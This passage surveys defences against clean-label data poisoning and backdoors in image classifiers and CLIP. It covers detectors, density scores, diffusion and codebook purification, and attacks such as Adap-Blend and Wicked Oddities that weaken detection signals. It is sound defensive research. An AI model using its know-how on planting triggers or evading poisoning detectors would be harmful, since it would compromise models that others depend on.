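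In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran the Bullseye Polytope attack with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the full CIFAR-10 training set. Deep k-NN cut the attack's success rate from 95–100% to 0–20%. Yet it removed only 13–44% of the poisoned images, even though k was 5,000, far more than twice their number. Most of the poisoned ship images presumably never got close enough to the frogs for the vote among their nearest neighbours to contradict their label. If those images were also harmless, Deep k-NN could stop the attack without removing them.

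### Inside another class's manifold

De Gaspari and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation. They describe each image by the statistics of a network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network at many depths. For every channel in each of these layers, they compute the mean and variance over the image. Together these numbers form the image's characteristic vector, which reflects fine texture as well as overall content. Computing the same statistics over all images with a given label gives that class's centroid. The distance from image x to class y is

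d(x, y) = Σ γᵢ [ β · D(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(y)) + (1 − β) · D(σᵢ²(x), σᵢ²(y)) ], summed over all layers i

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the means and variances in layer i, D is cosine distance, γᵢ is the layer's weight and β here balances means against variances. If the nearest centroid belongs to a class other than the image's label, the defence deletes the image. It needs a pretrained network but no verified images.

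De Gaspari and colleagues compared 200 altered images of ships with 200 clean ones and checked which of the altered images helped to poison a model. The effective ones overlapped almost exactly with images of frogs, while the failed ones stayed among the ships. Averaged over four networks, the defence cut the success rate of feature collision to 2.9%, Bullseye Polytope to 4.2% and gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

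These results contradict a simple "off-manifold" account of clean-label poisoning. An effective poisoned ship has a small b, so its off-manifold distance is also small. Its position would be normal for a frog, and only the label "ship" makes it suspicious. A filter that ignores labels, like VIBE's, would put it in the frog community and keep it.

The overlap comes from a two-dimensional projection, which can hide a gap in other dimensions. The defence's success is stronger evidence, but it shows only that most of the effective poisoned ships were closer to another class's centroid than to their own. An image can be closer to the frogs than to the ships and still be far from both. The main tests also used only one pair of classes.

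The difference from VIBE makes sense because a backdoor attacker only has to make the model learn the trigger, so the altered images don't have to resemble any other class.

This also suggests how VIBE stopped Witches' Brew. If the attack's images also lie among frogs in VIBE's self-supervised features, the community filter would have kept them. VIBE's pseudolabels would then be a likelier explanation, since they could relabel a "ship" with frog-like features as a frog.

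### Dense clusters within a class

CCA-UD, a defence that Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) describe in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, looks for separate groups within each class. It needs a few clean images of every class and a classifier trained on the suspect data. For each class, it takes five steps:

1. Compute the classifier's features for all images with that label.
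2. Reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. A point is at the core of a region if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8. Delete the few images outside every region.
4. Subtract the average features of the clean images of the class from the average features of each cluster.
5. Add this difference to the features of clean images from other classes. If enough of them now receive the label under examination, delete the cluster.

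Distances in a UMAP plot are unreliable, but CCA-UD uses the plot only to form groups. It performs steps 4 and 5 in the original feature space.

The last step is necessary because a clean class can also have several dense clusters. Suppose a classifier has three features: wings, webbed feet and the trigger. Clean airplanes average (5, 0, 0), and a poisoned cluster averages (2, 0, 6), so the difference is (−3, 0, 6). Adding this to a frog at (0, 5, 0), and setting negative values to zero as the method does, gives (0, 5, 6). If wings and the trigger count equally as evidence for "airplane", the classifier now labels the frog an airplane, by 6 to 5. A clean cluster of airplanes with large wings might average (6, 0, 0). Its difference is (1, 0, 0), and adding that to the frog doesn't change the label.

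Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD with up to 55% of a class poisoned. Their clean-label attacks put a small square on handwritten digits and a brightness ramp on pictures of clothes. They report that CCA-UD outperformed four earlier detectors in every case.

This method uses density to group the images, but it identifies poison by a group's effect on the classifier. The groups also come from a classifier trained with labels. Once that classifier has learned the backdoor, even slightly altered images can form their own cluster in its features. Many defences assume that this happens, which is called latent separability. This differs from VIBE's assumption, which concerns features learned without labels.

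### Local density and local dimensionality

Another approach scores each image by how sparse its neighbourhood is. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025, a different team from DBD's) applies this to CLIP's training data, which consists of image–caption pairs. An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of the pairs. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data, draws random batches of 2,048 pairs, and compares each image with its k = 16 nearest neighbours in the batch. This requires no clean data or class labels.

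The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the 16th neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares an image q with its neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = average of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), taken over the k nearest neighbours o

If q has a k-dist of 0.3 and each of its neighbours has a k-dist of 0.1, q's SLOF is 3. A related score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

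LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as a sphere around a point expands. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. Huang and colleagues use a maximum-likelihood estimator, which in its usual form is

LID = −k / Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ), summed over i = 1 to k

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. Take the two points that UMAP could not tell apart. The one in a crowded region has neighbours at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives an LID of 1.7. The isolated one has neighbours at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, which gives 68. A sphere around the isolated point stays empty for a long time and then takes in many points almost at once, as it would in a space of very high dimension.

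One nearby poisoned image is enough to reverse this result. If the isolated point has a neighbour at 0.1 instead of 10.0, its LID falls to 0.86, lower than that of the crowded point. The same thing seems to happen in practice. Huang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 0% means the ranking is exactly backwards. These results are for a patch trigger with false captions:

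| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images expected per batch | AUC, LID | AUC, k-dist | AUC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 0.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 205 | 1.2% | 95.4% | 63.0% |

At 10% poisoning, a poisoned image's 16 neighbours may all be poisoned and just as sparsely spread, so the SLOF ratio falls towards 1. Raising k to 256 brought SLOF's AUC back to nearly 100%. More surprisingly, k-dist still ranked every poisoned image above the clean ones at 5% poisoning, even though a batch then has enough poisoned images to supply all 16 neighbours. The poisoned images were apparently more spread out among themselves than the clean images were.

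Clean-label poison was harder to find. Huang and colleagues put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, "banana". With 0.07% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on a ResNet-50. SLOF had an AUC of 97.1%, but catching 95% of the poisoned images would mean flagging 11.2% of the clean ones, compared with 0.25% for the same patch with false captions. The clean-label attack also gave SLOF its lowest AUC on two other datasets (about 90% and 89%) and with a different image network (71.5%), though the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that network.

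This seems to contradict VIBE's claim that clean-label poison stands out, but the attacks differ. The patch is the only change to these images, whereas the attacks in VIBE's tests add stripes or adversarial noise. CLIP can learn a backdoor from patched images with accurate captions, so a clean-label attacker does not need to alter images strongly or make them harder to recognise, at least when the target is a model like CLIP.

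The ranking was still good enough for a defence. When Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the network, the clean-label ASR fell from 95.0% to 0.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.1% to 16.7%.

Sparse surroundings are a sign of unusual data, whether or not an attacker planted it. Huang and colleagues found placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available" among the highest-scoring images in a public dataset that they had not poisoned. They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. These had created an accidental backdoor in the trained model. A trigger recovered from that model made it give the cake caption to 92% of test images.

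### Distance from a class's surface at test time

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring *a*, the distance to the sheet of a single class, but it checks inputs to a trained model, not training images. The defender needs two to 20 clean images per class.

At each layer of the network, TED++ sorts the clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the first one from the predicted class. An ordinary airplane should have another airplane near the top of the list at most layers. A frog with a trigger, which the model labels "airplane", should be closer to frogs in the early layers.

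Rank alone can fail when an input is far from every clean image, because the nearest one may still be an airplane. TED++ therefore places a tube around each class's sheet, with a radius estimated from the distances between nearby clean images. If even the nearest airplane is farther away than this radius, the input gets the worst possible rank. For example, suppose there are 50 clean images, five from each of ten classes, and the nearest to the input is an airplane 4 units away. If the tube's radius is 3, the input's rank changes from 1 to 50.

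The ranks from all layers form a sequence. TED++ uses principal component analysis to learn the main patterns in the sequences of clean images, then rebuilds each input's sequence from those patterns. It flags the input if the rebuilt sequence differs greatly from the original.

With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ averaged an AUC of 96.7% over nine attacks, compared with 83.0% for TED, an earlier version that uses ranks without a tube. With two per class, the averages were 94.6% and 69.2%. The printed formula gives a radius of zero with two images per class, so the code probably follows a slightly different description elsewhere in the paper.

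None of the nine attacks is clean-label. TED++ might still work against a clean-label attack, because the triggered input it must detect at test time is much the same however the attacker planted the backdoor. Success would not show where the poisoned training images lie, though. Le and colleagues' plots for one attack also suggest that the distance between triggered and clean inputs depends on the layer. In those plots, triggered inputs start among clean ones, move away in the middle of the network and rejoin them near the end.

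### Detectors with verified images

Two detectors from late 2026 use a small set of verified images to look for clean-label poison in training data. SAGE, from Han and colleagues, needs only 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, but two of them must be known to be poisoned. The other 20 are clean, two from each class.

SAGE computes features with a network trained on CIFAR-100, so the poisoned data never influence them. It then gives each training image a score:

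score = Σ gⱼ · exp(τ · sⱼ) / Σ exp(τ · sⱼ), summed over the verified images j

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes images that score at least 0.5. With two poisoned and 20 clean examples, an image has to be noticeably more similar to the poisoned ones. If it is equally similar to all the clean examples, the required advantage is ln(10)/τ, or 0.18 when τ is 13. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one tuning test but 3.5 in another, which would raise the requirement to 0.65.

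Against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. No attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images deleted rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200, so it was important to cover every class.

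SAGE did less well on clean-label backdoors that altered 10% of one class. Three of the four attacks come from Wicked Oddities, a method that selects which images of the target class to poison. Activation Clustering, an older defence, splits each class into two groups and deletes the smaller one.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, SAGE | ASR, Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% |
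| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, Blend trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% |

Narcissus strengthens the evidence for the target class instead of suppressing it, so the result is relevant to VIBE's general claim. SAGE's success suggests that many Narcissus images resemble one another in features unrelated to the attack. SAGE compares images with known poison and does not measure their distance from the manifold, so the Narcissus images may still look like natural images of their class. Activation Clustering's low ASR is weaker evidence of a separate group, because ACC fell from 95.2% to 90.2% and the method may have deleted many clean images too.

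SCR, from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, needs no known poison but uses 30 clean images per class. It takes features from a classifier trained on the poisoned data and tries to rebuild each image's feature vector h from clean images with the same label:

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

Here hⱼ is the feature vector of clean image j, αⱼ is its weight, and λ discourages relying on only a few images. The residual, r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, is the part of h that SCR cannot rebuild. Its length estimates a, the distance to the image's own class. The estimate treats the space between clean images as part of the class, which can be wrong on a curved sheet. For example, if the clean images were spread around a circle, the centre would have a residual of zero even though it is not on the circle.

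SCR assumes that some of the residuals in a poisoned class share a common shift u. It examines a class further only if the class's shift is far larger than is typical of other classes. Within that class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u, not by the residual's overall length, and sets the cutoff using the clean images.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the direction matters by scoring images on the length of the residual alone. Averaged over all attacks, the share of poisoned images detected fell from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.8% to 25.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The share of clean images flagged also fell, so a stricter cutoff may explain part of the drop.

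Poisoned residuals can be easier to detect by their direction than by their length. Suppose clean residuals in 512 dimensions have lengths between 4 and 7 and point in random directions, and poisoning adds a shift of length 3, always in the same direction. A residual of length 5 typically grows to √(25 + 9) ≈ 5.8, which is still within the clean range. But in the direction of the shift, a clean residual of length 5 extends only about 5/√512 ≈ 0.2, while the poisoned one extends about 3.

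A shared direction alone is not proof of poisoning. When Yang and colleagues applied the score to every class without first checking the size of the shift, SCR flagged 47–63% of clean images. The community filter uses its threshold δ to deal with a similar problem.

On CIFAR-10, SCR detected almost every poisoned image in all four clean-label attacks. The table also includes FLARE, a detector that combines signals from many layers and needs no clean images.

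| Attack | Share of class poisoned | Poisoned images found, SCR | Clean images flagged, SCR | Poisoned images found, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 10% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| SIG | 10% | 100% | 1.7% | 97.0% |
| BAAT | 10% | 100% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| COMBAT | 50% | 99.96% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

FLARE flagged no clean images in the label-consistent and SIG tests, so these tests show little benefit from having clean examples. VIBE also found all the label-consistent images without clean examples, although more of the class was poisoned in its test. The benefit appears with BAAT, which uses attributes of an image's content as triggers, and COMBAT, which trains a network to generate triggers. In Yang and colleagues' plot for BAAT, poisoned and clean images overlap until SCR subtracts the part it can rebuild. A poisoned image can therefore look ordinary for its class and still share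 a small change with the other poisoned images.

### Which signals agree

| Method | Main sign of poison | Source of the features | Verified images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBE's community filter | A group far from all others | Suspect images, without labels | None |
| Deep k-NN | Neighbours with another label | Clean pretraining in the original tests | None |
| Characteristic vectors | Closest to another class's centroid | Pretrained network | None |
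| CCA-UD | A cluster whose features change other predictions | Suspect images and labels | Clean |
| CLIP density scores | Sparse surroundings | Suspect images and captions | None |
| TED++ | An unusual path through the layers | The model under test | Clean |
| SAGE | Similarity to known poison | A separate dataset | Clean and poisoned |
| SCR | A shared shift away from clean images | Suspect images and labels | Clean |

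VIBE's filter, GSSD's test for disruptive poisoning and the CLIP density scores target largely the same images, those far from natural data of any class. They work at different scales, since density scores can find a single isolated image, while the community filter needs a group large enough to form its own community.

Deep k-NN and characteristic vectors detect images that would be normal with a different label, as GSSD's test for non-disruptive poisoning does. This is a separate phenomenon, and the two kinds of detector could give opposite results for the same image. A feature-collision ship among frogs would fail Deep k-NN's vote but pass VIBE's filter. A compact group of 1,250 displaced airplanes would fail VIBE's filter but pass Deep k-NN's vote if k were below 1,250, because each image's k nearest neighbours would all be other displaced airplanes with the same label.

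CCA-UD and TED++ mainly detect a trained model's response to a trigger. They can succeed even if the poisoned training images look natural in self-supervised features, so their results are not evidence for or against VIBE's claim about where those images lie.

The results of SCR and the community filter both show that poisoned images tend to change in a similar way. SCR provides the stronger evidence that this shared change matters more than distance alone, but its features come from a classifier that may have learned the backdoor. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested VIBE or GSSD. Running SCR on VIBE's self-supervised features would show whether the shared change is present before a classifier learns the trigger.

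## Does projecting data onto a learned manifold remove the backdoor?

If an attack pushes images off the manifold, a defender could repair them instead of deleting them. The repair, a projection, replaces each image x with the nearest point of the manifold M:

π(x) = the point m in M that minimises ‖x − m‖

On the circle, projection returns the stray point at (1.3, 0) to (1, 0), where it started. A point that moved along the circle to (0.955, 0.296) stays there, because it is already on the manifold. Projection is therefore a second test of the manifold assumption, because it should remove an off-manifold alteration and leave an on-manifold one in place. However, a defender has to learn the manifold M from data that may itself contain poison.

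### Backdoors in compressed data

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. In *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024) fitted autoencoders and UMAP to poisoned datasets and trained classifiers on the compressed numbers, not on rebuilt images. Their clean-label attack stamped a small trigger on images of the target class and changed nothing else.

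| Dataset | Compression to two numbers | Accuracy without poison | ASR, poisoned-label | ASR, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 95% | 99% | 50% |
| MNIST | UMAP | 96% | 75% | About 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 50% | Up to 96% | 70% |

The most striking result is on CIFAR-10, where two numbers per image were too few to classify more than half the test images correctly but preserved enough of the trigger for the backdoor to work. If ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would produce an ASR of only about 6%. However, the autoencoder tests used a high poisoning rate, with the trigger on 5% of the dataset, which for a clean-label attack is about half of one class. Kreza and colleagues report no clean-label run on uncompressed images, so we can't tell whether compression weakened the backdoor.

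UMAP did much better on the clean-label attack, and 1% is close to what a classifier with no backdoor would score. UMAP arranges images by their neighbours, and a small trigger probably leaves a handwritten zero closest to the same other zeros, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce pixels, including the trigger's. But UMAP didn't stop the poisoned-label attack, and its two-dimensional embedding of CIFAR-10 was unusable because the classes overlapped too much. The 1% result therefore applies only to handwritten digits.

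These experiments provide little evidence about VIBE's claim, which concerns strongly altered images, but they show that a manifold learned from poisoned data is not necessarily clean.

### How the trigger gets into the manifold

A linear autoencoder shows the mechanism. Training it to minimise squared error makes it keep the directions in which the images vary most. If a share p of the images carries a trigger of length s, unrelated to the images' natural variation, the trigger adds a direction with variance

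p(1 − p)s²

Suppose the natural directions have variances of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, and the trigger turns four black pixels white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the trigger's squared length s² is 4. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger's variance is 0.19, the fourth largest. An autoencoder that compresses each image to three numbers discards the trigger, while one that keeps four reproduces it. At a rate of 1%, the trigger's variance falls to 0.04, and both autoencoders discard it.

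The example suggests that more poisoned images, a larger trigger and a more detailed manifold each help the trigger survive projection. Kreza and colleagues found that when they used a more detailed manifold, keeping 128 numbers per CIFAR-10 image, attacks succeeded with smaller triggers and fewer poisoned images.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can learn triggers too. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained one on a ten-class set of photographs with a poisoned-label attack on 10% of the data. The trigger appeared in about half of the training images labelled "garbage truck", but in 73.4% of the garbage-truck images the model generated. Of those generated images, 19.4% showed an actual garbage truck with the trigger, a combination absent from the training data, so the model had learned the trigger as a feature of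 garbage trucks in general.

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect for clean-label attacks. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with all or half of the target class altered, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. For comparison, they poisoned a normal training set directly at the equivalent rates of 5% and 2.5%.

| Attack | ASR at 5%, direct | ASR at 5%, generated images | ASR at 2.5%, direct | ASR at 2.5%, generated images |
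|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Label-consistent | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

Every generated image lies on the model's learned manifold by construction, so the manifold must have included these triggers. When half the class was clean, the models reproduced the triggers less reliably. An attacker who altered a tenth of a class would presumably have even less influence, but the experiments didn't test a fraction that small.

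A defender can avoid the problem by learning the manifold from other data. In *DataElixir*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) use diffusion models to clean poisoned training sets and assume that the defender can get a model trained on trustworthy images. They report that their method also works with a diffusion model trained on poisoned data, so this precaution may not always be necessary.

### Adding noise and removing it

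Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, use a diffusion model that someone else has already trained, so the poisoned images never influence it. The defence has three steps:

1. Add random noise ε to every training image: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The defender picks a noise level σ and sets α so that (1 − α)/α = σ².
2. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image behind x′.
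3. Train an ordinary classifier on the estimates, with the original labels.

For σ = 0.25, α is 0.94. The paper's formula uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so this noise has a standard deviation of about 32 brightness levels, twice the 16 levels that the attackers could use.

Denoising is only roughly a projection. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error learns to return the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose clean points are spread evenly around the unit circle and a noisy point lies at (1.3, 0). For σ = 0.25, the best estimate is about (0.98, 0), almost on the circle. For σ = 1, it is about (0.54, 0), because many points on the circle could have produced the noisy one. That estimate is 0.46 from the circle, while the noisy point was only 0.3 away. In photographs, such averaging appears as blur, which is a good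 reason to expect too much noise to damage clean images.

### What the certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Here the defender repeats all three steps many times with fresh noise, typically training over 1,000 classifiers, and lets them vote on a test image. If p is a cautious estimate of the share that vote for the winning label, and p is above one half, the label cannot change unless the attacker alters the training data by more than

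R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. This is a small allowance, because it has to cover the changes to all the training images together. A single image with every pixel value altered by 16 levels is already 3.48 from its original, and the attackers in the CIFAR-10 tests could alter 500 images.

The certificate also assumes an untouched test image, so it doesn't cover backdoors, where the attacker adds a trigger at test time. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and test backdoors only by experiment. They also note that attacks fail even at strengths far beyond those they can certify. Either the certificate is too conservative or the attacks are weaker than they could be.

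### Seven attacks, one informative backdoor

Hong and colleagues report that denoising reduced the success of seven clean-label attacks to 0–16%. Four of them use no trigger and aim to make a model misclassify one chosen test image: Poison Frogs (the original feature-collision attack), Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. The other three are backdoors: the label-consistent attack, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent.

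Denoising worked well against single-image attacks. When the defender fine-tuned an existing network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time without a defence. Under the 16-level limit, denoising with σ = 0.1 reduced its success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

The evidence on backdoors comes from one attack, Sleeper Agent, which worked against networks trained from scratch. The label-consistent and Hidden Trigger attacks succeeded only 1–7% of the time before any denoising, so there was almost nothing to remove. Sleeper Agent's training images don't show the trigger, which appears only at test time. The table includes two versions of the attack, one that limits the change to each pixel value to 16 levels and one that limits the total change to an image. The accuracies are for the first version.

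| Noise σ | Witches' Brew, 16-level limit | Sleeper Agent, 16-level limit | Sleeper Agent, limit on total change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 35.0% | 40.5% | 92.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 17.0% | 66.5% | 86.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 8.0% | 19.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 47.0% |

In one setting, light denoising raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%, well outside the paper's headline range. The paper doesn't explain this increase. Reducing the 16-level version's success rate to 8.0% lowered accuracy by 19 points. With more noise, attack success rates become uninformative, because a classifier that misclassifies half its test images will label about 6% of images from other classes as the target class by accident. VIBE's community filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points in its clean-label tests, partly because it leaves most images unchanged.

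### Rebuilding images from a codebook

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replace the slow step-by-step sampling of earlier purifiers with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The method then replaces each vector z with the closest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors:

e(z) = the codebook entry eₖ that minimises ‖z − eₖ‖

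A decoder rebuilds the image from the 64 chosen entries. Picking one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the whole image is encoded in 576 bits, or 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original. A small alteration that doesn't change which entry is closest disappears completely. During training, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharp, realistic results. Without it, the defence still stopped the attacks, but blurry images lowered the classifier's accuracy.

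Branch and colleagues trained the purifier on the poisoned dataset itself, with 1% of the images altered. They tested one backdoor, Narcissus, and two attacks that each target a single test image, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. They also tried JPEG compression.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, PureVQ-GAN | Success, JPEG | Accuracy, PureVQ-GAN | Accuracy, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
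| Narcissus | 44.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Gradient matching | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.4% | 90.4% |

PureVQ-GAN removed the Narcissus backdoor even though the purifier was trained on poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger apparently had too little influence to be encoded in the codebook. Lu and colleagues' diffusion models did reproduce the Narcissus trigger, but at least half of the target-class training images contained it.

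JPEG compression is the most useful comparison in the table because it uses no learned model of natural images. It discards fine detail that people barely notice, yet it stopped all three attacks about as well as projection onto the learned manifold did. Projection gave one to three points more accuracy. These attacks therefore seem to depend on fragile detail that almost any lossy copy would destroy. That detail may well lie off the manifold of natural images, but the results can be explained without assuming that it does.

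### Patterns that survive

Broad, smooth patterns are harder to remove than fine detail. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that aim to ruin a model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. They proved that adding noise to both poisoned and clean data never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but how quickly the difference fades depends on the pattern. Diffusion purification raised accuracy from 26% to 87% for one fine-grained attack, but only from 18% to 27% for a smooth one.

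SIG's stripes show why smoothness could matter. They add up to a distance of about 784 brightness levels, while noise at σ = 0.25 averages about 32 levels in any one direction in pixel space, including that of the stripe pattern. A denoiser that combines information from many pixels can therefore still detect the stripes, and may restore them as part of the picture. Adversarial noise can be just as large in total, but there is no reason to expect a denoiser to detect its particular pattern. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that diffusion models reproduced SIG more faithfully than the finer patterns of Narcissus and COMBAT.

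Some clean-label triggers keep an attack success rate above 50% after diffusion purification, as Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*.

A trigger that survives one purifier isn't necessarily on the manifold, because another purifier may remove it. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, compared purifiers on test images carrying triggers from poisoned-label attacks. For a blended noise pattern, the method of Zhou and colleagues left an attack success rate of 1.0% on CIFAR-10 but 96.7% on a set of larger photographs. SemPurify, which also uses a description of the image's content to guide the repair, reduced the rate on the larger photographs to 0.3%.

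### Off the manifold in pixels or in features

Purification can work against the kind of poisoned images that a filter like VIBE's would miss, because purification acts on pixels and such a filter relies on self-supervised features. The effective poisoned ships that De Gaspari and colleagues studied lay among frogs in a network's features, yet denoising and codebooks stop attacks of the same kind. This is probably because the perturbation looks unnatural in the pixels, and removing it returns the image's features to those of a ship.

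If purification fails to remove the backdoor, the reason is also unclear. The trigger may resemble natural image content, the purifier may have learned it from poisoned data, or the noise may have been too weak. Repeating the test with a purifier trained on trusted images would rule out the second explanation. Raising the noise level would help check the third, as long as the classifier stays accurate.

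Projection has barely been tested on the attacks behind VIBE's evidence. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Branch and colleagues tried SIG or CLBA, and the label-consistent attack hardly worked in Hong's experiments even without a defence. A direct test would purify the images from all three attacks with a model trained on clean data, and compute their features in a fixed self-supervised network before and after purification. If the images that had formed a separate group now fell among the clean airplanes, the displacement would come from something that projection can remove. If they stayed apart but the backdoor no longer worked, the displacement that the community filter detects would not be what makes the attack work.

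## When does the signal weaken?

The community filter works only if the altered images leave the manifold of natural data, the features still show this, and the dataset divides into one group per class plus a single group of poisoned images. An attacker or an unusual dataset can break any of these conditions. Sabolić and colleagues tested a few such cases in the VIBE paper. For the others, we have to infer the likely outcome from the steps of the algorithm or from tests of similar detectors.

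### Images that stay near natural data

A clean-label attack can work without strongly altering the images, but it needs more of them. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images of the target class and changed nothing else. With 750 altered images, 1.5% of the training set, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. With false labels, the same patch succeeded 69% of the time using only five images. A patch this small should barely change an image's self-supervised features, so the filter would probably leave all 750 among the clean images of their class. The VIBE paper does not test a clean-label attack that adds only a patch.

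Some triggers imitate effects found in real photographs. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested a reflection, like one from a window, and a slight warping. With 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, these attacks succeeded 38% and 29% of the time, compared with 98% for adversarial noise. On ImageNet, the reflection reached 74%, the adversarial noise 46% and the warping 20%, although the attacker needed each poisoned image to appear 50 times in training. Natural-looking triggers are therefore not always weaker. Real photographs also contain reflections, so images with this trigger may well lie on the manifold, as may the GAN-made images of Turner and colleagues.

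An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to classify. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) found in *Wicked Oddities* that SIG succeeds more often when the poisoned images are harder examples of their class. One of their selection methods picks images that lie far from the rest of the class in the features of a pretrained self-supervised network. The attacker then has less need to make the images harder to classify, which removes the main reason to expect a strong alteration.

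Choosing such images should affect some geometric detectors differently from others. The images lie in sparse regions, so a density score may rank them as suspicious. The community filter, however, detects poisoned images only if they form a group, and unusual images have no particular reason to resemble one another. With a faint trigger, they would probably remain scattered, and the filter would keep them.

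### Attacks on latent separability

Qi and colleagues (2023) challenged latent separability, the assumption that poisoned images form their own cluster in a trained model's features. Their two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, assign the target label to only some of the triggered images, as Lukas and Kerschbaum describe. The rest keep their correct labels, so a frog with the trigger may be labelled "airplane" or "frog", and the model can't rely on the trigger alone. This weakens the trigger's influence on the features and keeps poisoned images closer to clean ones.

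Sabolić and colleagues ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Defence | ASR, Adap-Patch | ASR, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 64.9% |
| DBD | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| ASD | 100% | 93.9% |
| VIBE | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| VIBE with the simpler label model | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| VIBE on frozen DINOv2 features | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The results for VIBE, 8.6% and 9.0%, provide little evidence about the manifold assumption. Both attacks use false labels, so the filter should keep their images and the rest of VIBE should correct the labels. The table supports this reading, since replacing the label model with a simpler one moved the two results in opposite directions, and better features nearly eliminated both backdoors.

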